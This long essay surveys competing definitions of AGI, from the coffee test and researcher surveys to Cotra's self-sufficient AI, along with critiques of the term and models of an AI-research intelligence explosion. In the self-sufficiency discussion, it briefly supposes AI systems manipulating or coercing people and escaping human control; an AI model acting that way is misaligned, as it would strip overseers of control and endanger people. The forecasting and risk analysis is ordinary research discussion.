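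The coffee test comes from a 2007 prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee", quoted in Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007). Adams and colleagues turned this into a test in which a robot arrives at an ordinary home. The owner has agreed to take part but has no connection to the researchers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen, locate the coffee and equipment, make the coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions but may not get physical help.

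Most ten-year-olds could do this after some practice. A robot would need to combine vision, speech, planning and careful handling of unfamiliar objects without anyone setting up the problem for it. Adams and colleagues thought cheating would be extremely difficult, because the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore.

I.J. Good and other early AI researchers had similar hopes for chess, but chess computers turned out to be unable to do anything else. MIRI adds the example of Google's driverless car, which in 2013 relied on precise maps of almost every road it used. A robot that had practised in thousands of kitchens might make excellent coffee and be unable to change a bed. Passing the coffee test would be an impressive result in robotics but would cover only a small part of one job on Nilsson's list, "Maid and Housekeeping Cleaner".

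### What the surveys ask

Surveys of AI researchers ask about all work in two ways, by task and by occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defines full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning unaided machines can do each of them better and more cheaply than people.

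Both questions include the instruction "*Think feasibility, not adoption*". FAOL requires only that machines "could be built" for any occupation. Both conditions would be met if every job were automatable but people still held all of them because nobody had made the robots or because the law forbade their use.

Both questions also leave out anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. That exception is hard to apply because respondents have to decide for themselves whether a preference for humans counts. Some parents, for example, would want a person to look after their child even if a robot were safer, more patient and cheaper.

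An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so HLMI and FAOL should arrive at about the same time. Yet respondents have consistently put FAOL more than sixty years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The FAOL question follows others about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific occupations, and thinking about examples may change people's expectations. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought about adoption despite being told not to. Or they may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If the last explanation is right, some of the HLMI forecasts are only about cognitive work.

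Summaries of these surveys can mix up two definitions of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom's older definition required machines to practise *most* professions as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, already used a stricter one, "every task better and more cheaply". Attaching the older definition to dates from the later surveys makes researchers look much more pessimistic about the pace of progress than they were. The groups of respondents also differed. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were among the most cited authors in AI, while 72 came from a conference on AGI.

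Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked when AI would be able to automate 90 per cent, and then 99 per cent, of the tasks that people are currently paid to do. This wording fixes the list of tasks, so jobs that disappear later don't affect the answer. Because both thresholds are below 100 per cent, a single task that is hard to automate can't delay the date indefinitely. The median respondent expected the step from 90 to 99 per cent to take another 25 years, as long as it would take to reach 90 per cent.

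### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Cotra's milestone of self-sufficient AI is reached when AI systems could keep copying themselves if every human died. Its requirements are based on what the machines would need to do this, and it doesn't mention jobs.

First, the AI systems would have to stay switched on. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, the grid and the data centres, and replace whatever wore out, including other robots. The AI systems could make some extra copies of themselves by running more efficiently on the chips they had. To make more, they would need new hardware, so robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power plants. In the longer term, the AI systems would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with pollution from their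 own industry and with rarer dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

AI and robots would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. In Cotra and Lee's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a good enough learner could recover the rest by trial and error. Training works best for routine tasks, so handling rare breakdowns, which produce little training data, would depend more on trial and error.

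Self-sufficiency is less demanding than HLMI. The machines don't have to be better or cheaper than people, only good enough to sustain themselves. They also don't have to cut hair or guide tourists, since there would be no human customers. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes "barely self-sufficient AI" from the much later stage of supremacy in AI production, when human help would only get in the way of making chips and power plants. She argues that by then people would be no help with almost any physical goal whose success an outsider could judge, such as mining ore or launching a rocket.

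Coinlive reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, similarly defines AGI as AI that could carry on civilisation by itself if all humans suddenly disappeared and it were loaded into robot bodies. Buterin admits that this is very hard to measure. His definition assumes the robot bodies, whereas Cotra's requires the robots to exist already.

| Definition | What machines must do | Ability or deployment? |
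|---|---|---|
| Employment test | The jobs that people do | Ability, in Nilsson's later version |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | Ability, in a live demonstration |
| HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Ability |
| FAOL | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Ability |
| Buterin's AGI | Carry on civilisation, if given robot bodies | Ability |
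| Self-sufficient AI | Maintain and copy themselves without people | Both |

An AI that could run every power station might meet Buterin's definition even if people had never let it do so and had built few robots, but the power would probably fail if everyone died. Cotra's milestone depends on deployment, which she counts as an advantage. She expects the AI industry to automate its own supply chain within a couple of years of being able to, since it sells little directly to consumers, faces little regulation and can take over slow suppliers. This dependence also makes sense for the danger she has in mind, because AI can't outlast us without robots to maintain its hardware, whatever its abilities.

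### Robots in late 2026

Moravec's paradox, which Scientific American dates to 1988, is that tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa. Experts still underestimate it. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 expected AI to be able to wire a new house in about 17 years and to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics in about 27. Three years later, Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, but electricians still wire new houses.

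Production of humanoid robots is growing very fast, though nobody knows exactly how fast. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports worldwide counts of 19,100 from one analyst firm and more than 22,000 from another, Counterpoint Research, whose figure is up almost 300 per cent in a year. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a third count of nearly 25,000. Chinese industry groups give higher figures for China alone, from 30,000 to more than 40,000. Counterpoint has since counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter (Infox.ru, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026).

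Shipment counts don't show whether the robots do useful work. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry report that the sector has moved beyond small trials into routine use. But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026), which covers the same announcement, describes manufacturers putting robots on "trial factory lines". At the Beijing conference where the report appeared, humanoids sorted smartphones on a conveyor belt and demonstrated how to inspect a power facility. Inspection is one of the jobs that self-sufficient AI would need done, but a trade show demonstration is weak evidence that a robot can do it for years.

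Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoids aren't very useful but disagree about why. Lee blames their bodies. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard, and no robot hand comes close to a human one in touch and precision. The debate also covers the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers can't collect the data to train a robot because they lack sensors to record what a skilled hand feels. Other kinds of sensor might make up for this, as lidar and radar make up for the limits of cameras in driverless cars.

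Cotra thinks the robots' "brains" are probably the bigger problem. Google DeepMind has shown general-purpose robots coping with small changes in their surroundings, and she expects this technology to improve a lot in the next few years. She also expects the automation of physical work to follow the pattern of cognitive work, where separate programs handled arithmetic and chess before one kind of model learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

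If Cotra is right, the number of robots matters less than it seems to, because better software could make existing robots useful. But even fast growth in production may not help if Lee is right. If companies make 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double production every year, they will have made more than 100 million by the end of 2036, a number Lee mentions as a possible workforce. But if each robot needed a repair every week because a motor in its elbow wore out, keeping just one million of them at work would take 52 million repairs a year.

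Driverless taxis show how long a working machine can take to become common. MIRI was already writing about the surprising success of Google's driverless car in 2013. Its successor, Waymo, now gives more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. On 11 November, however, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

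Waymo reports that its software is better than a human driver at avoiding injuries on the roads where it operates. But HLMI and FAOL also require machines to be cheaper than people and to do the whole job, which for a taxi driver includes driving on freeways and through roadworks. Lee recalls that Waymo's software already handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to handle the rest.

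Lee expects other physical work to follow the same pattern, with specialised machines doing 95 to 99 per cent of a job and a person carrying parts to the machine, unloading the truck or fixing what breaks. Such an economy could be very productive without coming close to this threshold. He would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, even with clumsy hands, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs to suit them.

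### Whether intelligence needs a body

Supporters of this threshold want to know when AI would stop relying on people. They can't find this out by measuring its intelligence. A paralysed scientist, for example, is as intelligent as one who can walk, but relies on other people every day. It therefore seems unfair to withhold the name AGI from a system because it has no hands, which is a good reason to prefer a name such as "full automation" for this threshold.

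The objection also assumes that only the lack of a body keeps AI from doing physical work. Cotra and Lee discuss a way to separate physical limits from cognitive ones, in which AI directs unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces. A paralysed electrician could talk such a helper through much of the wiring of a house. An AI that could do the same would lack only the hands, but one that misread the fuse box or couldn't work out why a cable wouldn't fit would also lack some of the electrician's understanding. The method wouldn't work for every task, since nobody could talk a beginner through delicate surgery, but it would show how much of the problem is cognitive.

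### Whether this threshold comes too late

A more damaging objection is that this definition sets the milestone too late. AI could destroy millions of office jobs or help someone build a weapon long before it could replace every plumber. Cotra calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and warns against waiting for it before taking precautions. She writes that AI systems that still needed people for physical work might take over by manipulating or coercing them.

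Tracking the number of people needed to keep AI systems running would give more warning than a single date, because researchers could see the number fall over the years. Cotra would like to know the current number, and guesses tens of millions. Once it fell to the thousands, AI systems would need only a small group of willing or coerced helpers to escape human control.

Lee doubts that the number of people required could fall to a few thousand without robots that match people. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables and be present at a particular mine in Chile, and these jobs are too scattered for so few people to do. He thinks a society in which AI made all the important decisions would still need tens of millions of people for physical work. But he also thinks such a society could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything affordably,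 so even on his view, counting the people required would give a much earlier warning than HLMI or FAOL.

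## The case against any single AGI threshold

Some critics object to the idea that any one threshold is worth calling AGI. The objections so far have been to particular thresholds, for example that AI research is too narrow to count as general, or that full automation comes too late to serve as a warning.

### Naming the milestone instead

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in 2026 that it was time to stop using the term "AGI". She describes it as a "fuzzy cloud" of related meanings. Many useful concepts are fuzzy, including love and justice, and the vagueness of AGI did no harm while AI was far from all of its meanings. In the early 2000s, researchers only needed a word to contrast with narrow AI. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. When someone mentions AGI, one listener may think of o3, a model OpenAI released in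 2025, another of AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third of a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain.

Because AI's abilities are uneven, Toner expects long gaps between when it meets one of these definitions and when it meets the next. If AI had improved as evenly as a child growing up, it might have met them all at about the same time. By February 2026, serious people had claimed on at least three occasions that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

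Toner finds that people use the term "AGI" for two purposes. One is to predict that life will change completely once AGI exists. She advises people who use it this way to name the milestone that would cause the change and explain why, and she suggests four possible milestones.

| Toner's milestone | What it could lead to | Closest of the four thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research and development | An intelligence explosion | AI research |
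| AI as adaptable as people | Massive, permanent job losses | Cognitive work, though it concerns learning more than performance |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI that could do without people | All work, though it demands less |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status | A duty to treat AI very differently | None |

Other people use "AGI" only to say that AI still has a long way to go. Toner suggests that they say this directly or use "superintelligence", a term that is just as fuzzy but refers to something further away.

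Her list has no equivalent of non-embodied science. It also leaves out AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks, although Google DeepMind and Hassabis define AGI in similar terms. Toner agrees with Cotra that such phrases lose people's attention, and prefers vivid milestones such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. These milestones are good for showing how much change someone expects, but less useful as warnings, because most of the change would already have happened by the time they were reached.

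Naming a milestone still leaves some vagueness. "Fully automated AI research" could mean SAR, Cotra's 25% test or supremacy, and a company might reach these at different times. But people who disagree about which one it means are at least looking at the same laboratory and the same kind of evidence, unlike people who disagree about whether AGI means o3 or a conscious machine.

"Superintelligence" may not stay useful for long. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, reports that President Trump urged the United Nations in September to call frontier AI "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. If that usage spreads, the word will cover existing systems, and it will have the same problem as AGI.

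The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area as the destination of a drive from New York. At the start, "the Bay Area" is precise enough to tell the driver which way to go. Near the end, the driver has to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose, so the name is no longer precise enough, even though the Bay Area is a real place.

Toner also thinks the term AGI "had a good run", so she and Irving agree that it was useful for most of its history. Irving's comparison answers people who conclude from today's arguments over definitions that AGI never meant anything. It helps less with the practical problem of preparing for AGI, because the definitions may be much further apart than the cities of the Bay Area. Suppose AI reaches the narrowest threshold in 2028 and the broadest in 2038. In 2008 those dates were 20 and 30 years away, and using one word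 for both did little harm. In 2026 they are two and 12 years away, and a government would prepare very differently for each.

### Whether any threshold has sudden effects

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to treating AGI as a milestone, however clearly it is defined. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and it changed world politics almost at once. Kapoor and Narayanan expect neither to be true of AGI, and they see no reason for businesses or governments to act differently if a company declares that it has built AGI.

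Their main argument is that technology affects the economy only as people adopt it. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, because companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3 per cent a year, and it was transformative because it continued for decades. As AI takes over some tasks, people will also move to others that it can't yet do.

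Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish capability, the ability to solve a given task, from power, the ability to change the world. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes both. Proving theorems is a capability, but an AI can order materials and direct experiments only if people let it. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people can keep control of AI however capable it becomes. The same distinction makes OpenAI's definition hard to test. Whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society allows it to run large experiments on people, which no laboratory test can determine. Benchmarks are easier to run, but they encourage companies to raise scores without making their systems more useful.

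The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most eager adopters, rather than the most cautious, set the pace. Hospitals have been slow to use AI that predicts sepsis, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without involving their institutions. AI companies are even more eager, face little regulation, know how to use AI, and can immediately use a new model in their own research. Slow adoption in hospitals wouldn't stop progress from accelerating at these companies. The AI Futures Project agrees that the acceleration would be continuous, but argues that continuous change can still be dangerously fast.

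This reply is strong for AI research but weaker for the rest of the economy. Some doctors have quickly adopted ChatGPT for second opinions, but they still do their jobs themselves.

The two sides later found that they agreed on more than their essays suggested. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, their joint November 2025 essay in Asterisk, defines "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts, works autonomously and cooperates at least as well as the best people. They agree that AI will broadly be a normal technology before that point, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. When AI takes over one task, people can move to another, but strong AGI would also be better than people at adapting to the new task.

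The argument that no threshold matters holds only as long as AI leaves people with other work to do. For strong AGI, Kapoor and Narayanan argue instead that developers can't build it in a laboratory because it would have to learn from long use in the real world. That claim concerns how soon strong AGI could arrive, and it doesn't show that its arrival would make little difference.

They also make an exception for AI research. In their 2025 essay, they accept that recursive self-improvement might have sudden effects and call for early warning systems, but they note that definitions of AGI don't capture it. Narayanan returned to the subject in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how far AI had automated the company's work. He expects that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs would not cause a sudden change, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work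 between tasks. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code and still need engineers. But he thinks people could lose control if AI improved itself in a closed loop without them, and that regulating such loops would be better than limiting computing power.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that they would measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Dwarkesh Patel puts more weight on AI's success at tasks with checkable answers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that automated AI research will make so much progress in one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

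### Who benefits from the word

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call AGI "a vague signifier" that helps technology executives raise billions while avoiding accountability. They argue that people define it to suit their own business. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, for instance, tied AGI to $100 billion in profit.

Hanna and Bender think the promise of AGI has done damage, partly by making a program that predicts words look like an answer to social problems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has suggested that AI's emissions don't matter much because AGI will solve climate change. They say the promise also distracts from what people would lose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed a "universal basic compute" that would give everyone a share of AGI's computing power, but that could not meet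 all their needs. They also say the promise helped to motivate the Stargate data-centre project and a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

AI Now's *AI's False Gods* (2025) adds that talk of AGI makes its development seem inevitable, because if one company doesn't build it, another will. Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends the criticism to the whole field. She writes that John McCarthy and his colleagues chose the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s partly to appeal to funders and to distance themselves from the rival field of cybernetics.

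A term can help sell a product and still refer to something real, as "antibiotic" does. Some of the AI industry's fiercest opponents also talk about AGI, because they want to prevent it. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, reply that "doomers" and "boosters" are "two sides of the same coin", since both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. That may be true of some of them, but people who campaign for a ban usually think a ban could work.

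The critique is weakest where it depends on AI being unable to do much. In September 2026, Gebru and Bender argued in *主張：「超知能」近づく？* that AI's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. Two months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard to dismiss as hype.

Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, avoids this problem by arguing that hype is harmful, whether or not it describes AI accurately, because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry. This criticism would still apply if AI became extremely capable, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular threshold is real or when AI will reach it.

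OpenAI now seems less attached to the term. *Why there is no AGI*, a post in the newsletter natlikethat, reports that Altman has called AGI "not a super-useful term". If AGI is a sales pitch, companies can switch to another term.

### Whether people are the right yardstick

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues, rejects human ability as the standard. The paper argues that people seem general to themselves because they judge by the tasks evolution prepared them for. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only compared with other people.

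Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argues that the brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

But human ability can be a useful standard for AI without being general, because people currently do the work. An employer who wants to know whether AI can do the accounts doesn't care that most possible tasks are beyond any accountant.

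As a replacement, the paper proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can learn to outperform people at anything they can do and also learn useful tasks that they can't. The measure is how fast a system acquires new skills. Evaluators could time a system's progress on a sample of unfamiliar tasks instead of using an endless list of tests.

How fast a system learns depends on the standard it has to reach. Suppose one system learns to process 90 per cent of insurance claims correctly after two hours of practice but never gets above 95 per cent. Another needs five hours to reach 90 per cent and 20 hours to reach 99 per cent. The first learns faster if 90 per cent is good enough, but only the second can learn a job that requires 99 per cent. SAI's standard is based on human performance for every task that people can do. For other tasks, the paper requires "utility" but doesn't define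 it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because any system has limited resources. An AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry should do each task worse than a specialist would. Claude's part in the Riemann proof is some evidence against this, since Claude models also write software and run shops. But the paper allows for general systems that specialise internally, which makes its prediction hard to refute.

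### Which objections apply to precise milestones

Toner argues only against the word "AGI", and she recommends replacing it with milestones much like SAR. The argument for SAI also does little to undermine SAR, which compares AI with the best human researchers but doesn't assume that they are good at everything.

Even a precise milestone depends on a particular mix of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* proves that a very small change in the mix can turn a pass into a fail. If a test requires success at 99 per cent of research tasks, a system that fails at only one kind of task will pass while that kind makes up 1 per cent of the total. The same system will fail once the share rises to 1.1 per cent. This could matter for SAR, because research is likely to shift towards the tasks that are hardest for AI.

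Kapoor and Narayanan's argument applies to what people expect to follow from SAR. A company could reach SAR long before it had noticeable effects on the rest of the economy. SAR also does not require the closed loop that worries Narayanan, because a company that would choose AI over the world's best researchers if it could have only one might still employ both. Regulators who accept his argument would therefore monitor how much of the research process people still oversee, as well as how good the AI is.

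Hanna and Bender's suspicion also applies to precise milestones, because the companies that would announce them also hold the evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raised similar doubts about recursive self-improvement in the week that Anthropic planned to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. He noted that Anthropic had redacted the evidence METR found most useful. A precise claim is easier to disprove than a claim to have built AGI, but only if someone outside the company can check the evidence.

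## Would automated AI research soon bring the other three?

Many forecasters watch AI research because they expect its automation to lead quickly to the automation of science, all cognitive work and all work. If they are right, AI will reach all four thresholds within a short time, and the narrowest is the one to prepare for. If they are wrong, an AI company could automate all its research and get somewhat better models each year, while biologists, lawyers and electricians worked much as before.

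The expectation that automated AI research would soon bring the other three depends on two claims, and someone can accept one and doubt the other. The first is that AI that does AI research would make its own progress faster and faster. The second is that the resulting systems would be good at biology, law and wiring as well as at AI research.

### How the feedback loop works

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* asks whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the same number of chips, would at least double the algorithms' quality. If so, each doubling of the number of digital researchers would improve the algorithms enough to let the same chips run twice as many researchers.

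Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much AI work a company gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let L be the amount of research labour. A simple model is

growth rate of A = k × A^(−b) × L^a

where k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps. With a at 0.6, twice as much labour raises the growth rate by about half, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly the easy ideas run out. With b at 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent if labour stays the same.

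While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, doubling A also doubles L, because the same chips now do twice as much research work. Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(a − b)

Each doubling of A takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up if a is larger than b (a/b > 1).

| a | b | a/b | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
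|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | About 7% less |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | About 7% more |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | About 13% less |

A ratio above 1 means that progress would accelerate, but it could still be too slow for anyone to notice soon. With the values in the top row, progress would take about 13 years to become ten times as fast if the first doubling took a year, or a little over three years if the first doubling took three months. With the values in the bottom row, which have the same ratio, it would take about half as long.

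### Estimates of the ratio

The most-cited estimate comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and found central values for the ratio between 1.2 and 1.9. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

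With a ratio near 1.2, that speed requires large exponents or first doublings much shorter than a year. Short first doublings are plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas it now employs thousands of people. The ratio is less certain, because the data are limited and come from years when human labour and computing power grew together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. The ratio could also fall as the easy ideas run out.

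The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough mediocre ones could replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this is implausible because no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks per chip).

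The share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labour available both matter, and neither can make up for a lack of the other. Given Tadepalli's figure for how well one task substitutes for another, if AI could do only half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output to at most about six times what the human researchers produce alone. At 90 per cent of tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. An AI that could do nearly every task would still add little if the company had enough chips for only a few copies.

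Capability and efficiency each have their own version of the ratio, and progress keeps accelerating only if both exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulations.

The 49 per cent figure is more a measure of the uncertainty in the data than a forecast. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and including it would probably lower the figure.

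Other models depend more on guesswork. 80,000 Hours considers the model by Tom Davidson of Forethought, an Oxford research institute, the most complete account of both the feedback and the limits that would eventually stop it. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complained that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies.

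Forecasting models can also underestimate how much AI speeds up research. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one its forecasters now infer from METR's study.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power at AI companies, and two versions of their model gave opposite answers. Labour and computing power are strong substitutes in the main version, but strong complements in the version where experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

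Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. Suppose the two matter equally and AI increases research labour tenfold while computing power stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output after a tenfold rise in labour |
|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 times |
| 1 (Cotra's simple model) | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times |
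| 0 (fixed proportions) | No increase |

The estimate in Whitfill and Wu's second version is close to zero, so nearly all of the extra researchers would be waiting for chips.

Even an elasticity of 1 could stop progress from accelerating. Suppose a/b is 1.9 when labour and computing power grow together, and each contributes half of the effect. If only labour grows, a/b falls to 0.95, which is below 1, so progress slows down.

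The disagreement is over whether small experiments can show what will work in a very large model. Chan and colleagues consider this unsettled. Results from small experiments may not hold for the largest models, but researchers can already predict some large-model results from very small experiments, and AI might find better ways to do so. Whitfill and Wu had little data on what companies spend on research computing and wages, so their estimates are inconclusive. AI that chose experiments better than people do would also learn more with the same chips.

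Training takes time as well as chips. A large training run can last three months or more, which would limit a company to about four new generations a year even if its AI produced new ideas much faster than that. The company could still improve its existing models between runs, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either would help.

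If experiments turn out to be the limit, progress would continue because companies would keep buying chips, but it would depend on chip factories and power plants, which take years to build.

### Whether the gains would spread to other work

Dwarkesh Patel thought until recently that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and AI's progress in mathematics played a large part in changing his mind. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

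Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's criticism that AI has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics, but argues that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts such as topology, and value a long list of proved conjectures much less. AI companies mainly want to know which methods make a model smarter or cheaper to train, so a machine that persistently tries combinations of existing ideas would be very useful. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented two years earlier.

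The example benefits from hindsight, because researchers in 2015 had many other ideas to combine, and trying them all would have used a lot of computing power. The best agents fell far short in Epoch AI's rediscovery test, which is a more direct check.

Even if Patel is right about AI research, the improved AI would still have to become good at work whose results nobody can check automatically. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can make up for this shortage by learning from their own successful attempts, but they can't do so as easily where results are slow or hard to check.

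A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures of general ability already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that learning methods tend to work far beyond the problem they were made for. For example, researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it also works well for generating images.

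Patel also helped to fund a study that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, than better model designs did. Most of the better data came from improved filtering and from text generated by models, and AI researchers can filter and generate text without being experts in law or medicine. This is evidence that automated researchers could improve their own data. But the study covers only public datasets and pre-training, and the demonstrations that companies collect from experts are used in later stages.

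Patel acknowledges that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and thinks the resulting AI would be as general as a person. But GPT-6 also benefited from about six years of new chips and data. Although automated researchers could produce six years' worth of ideas in one year, they could not produce six years' worth of chips in that time.

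Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project instead considers AI's need for so much data a flaw that automated researchers would fix. A trainee lawyer learns the job from far fewer documents than a language model reads, so learning from less data is possible. Nobody knows how long automated researchers would take to work out how AI could do the same, and they might need to run large experiments.

### The time to build robots and factories

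An AI that did all cognitive work could design robots, but someone would still have to build them. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from Forethought, describes another feedback loop, in which robots build more robots. Forethought expects it to start later than the software loop and run more slowly. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years. Forethought's rough guess for robots is one to four years. At that rate, a 32-fold improvement (five doublings) would take 5 to 20 years unless AI researchers sped it up. Building a robot also takes much longer than copying a program.

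AI could direct human workers in the meantime. Forethought estimates that this might raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase in *The industrial explosion* |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times |
| More manual workers | About 2 times |

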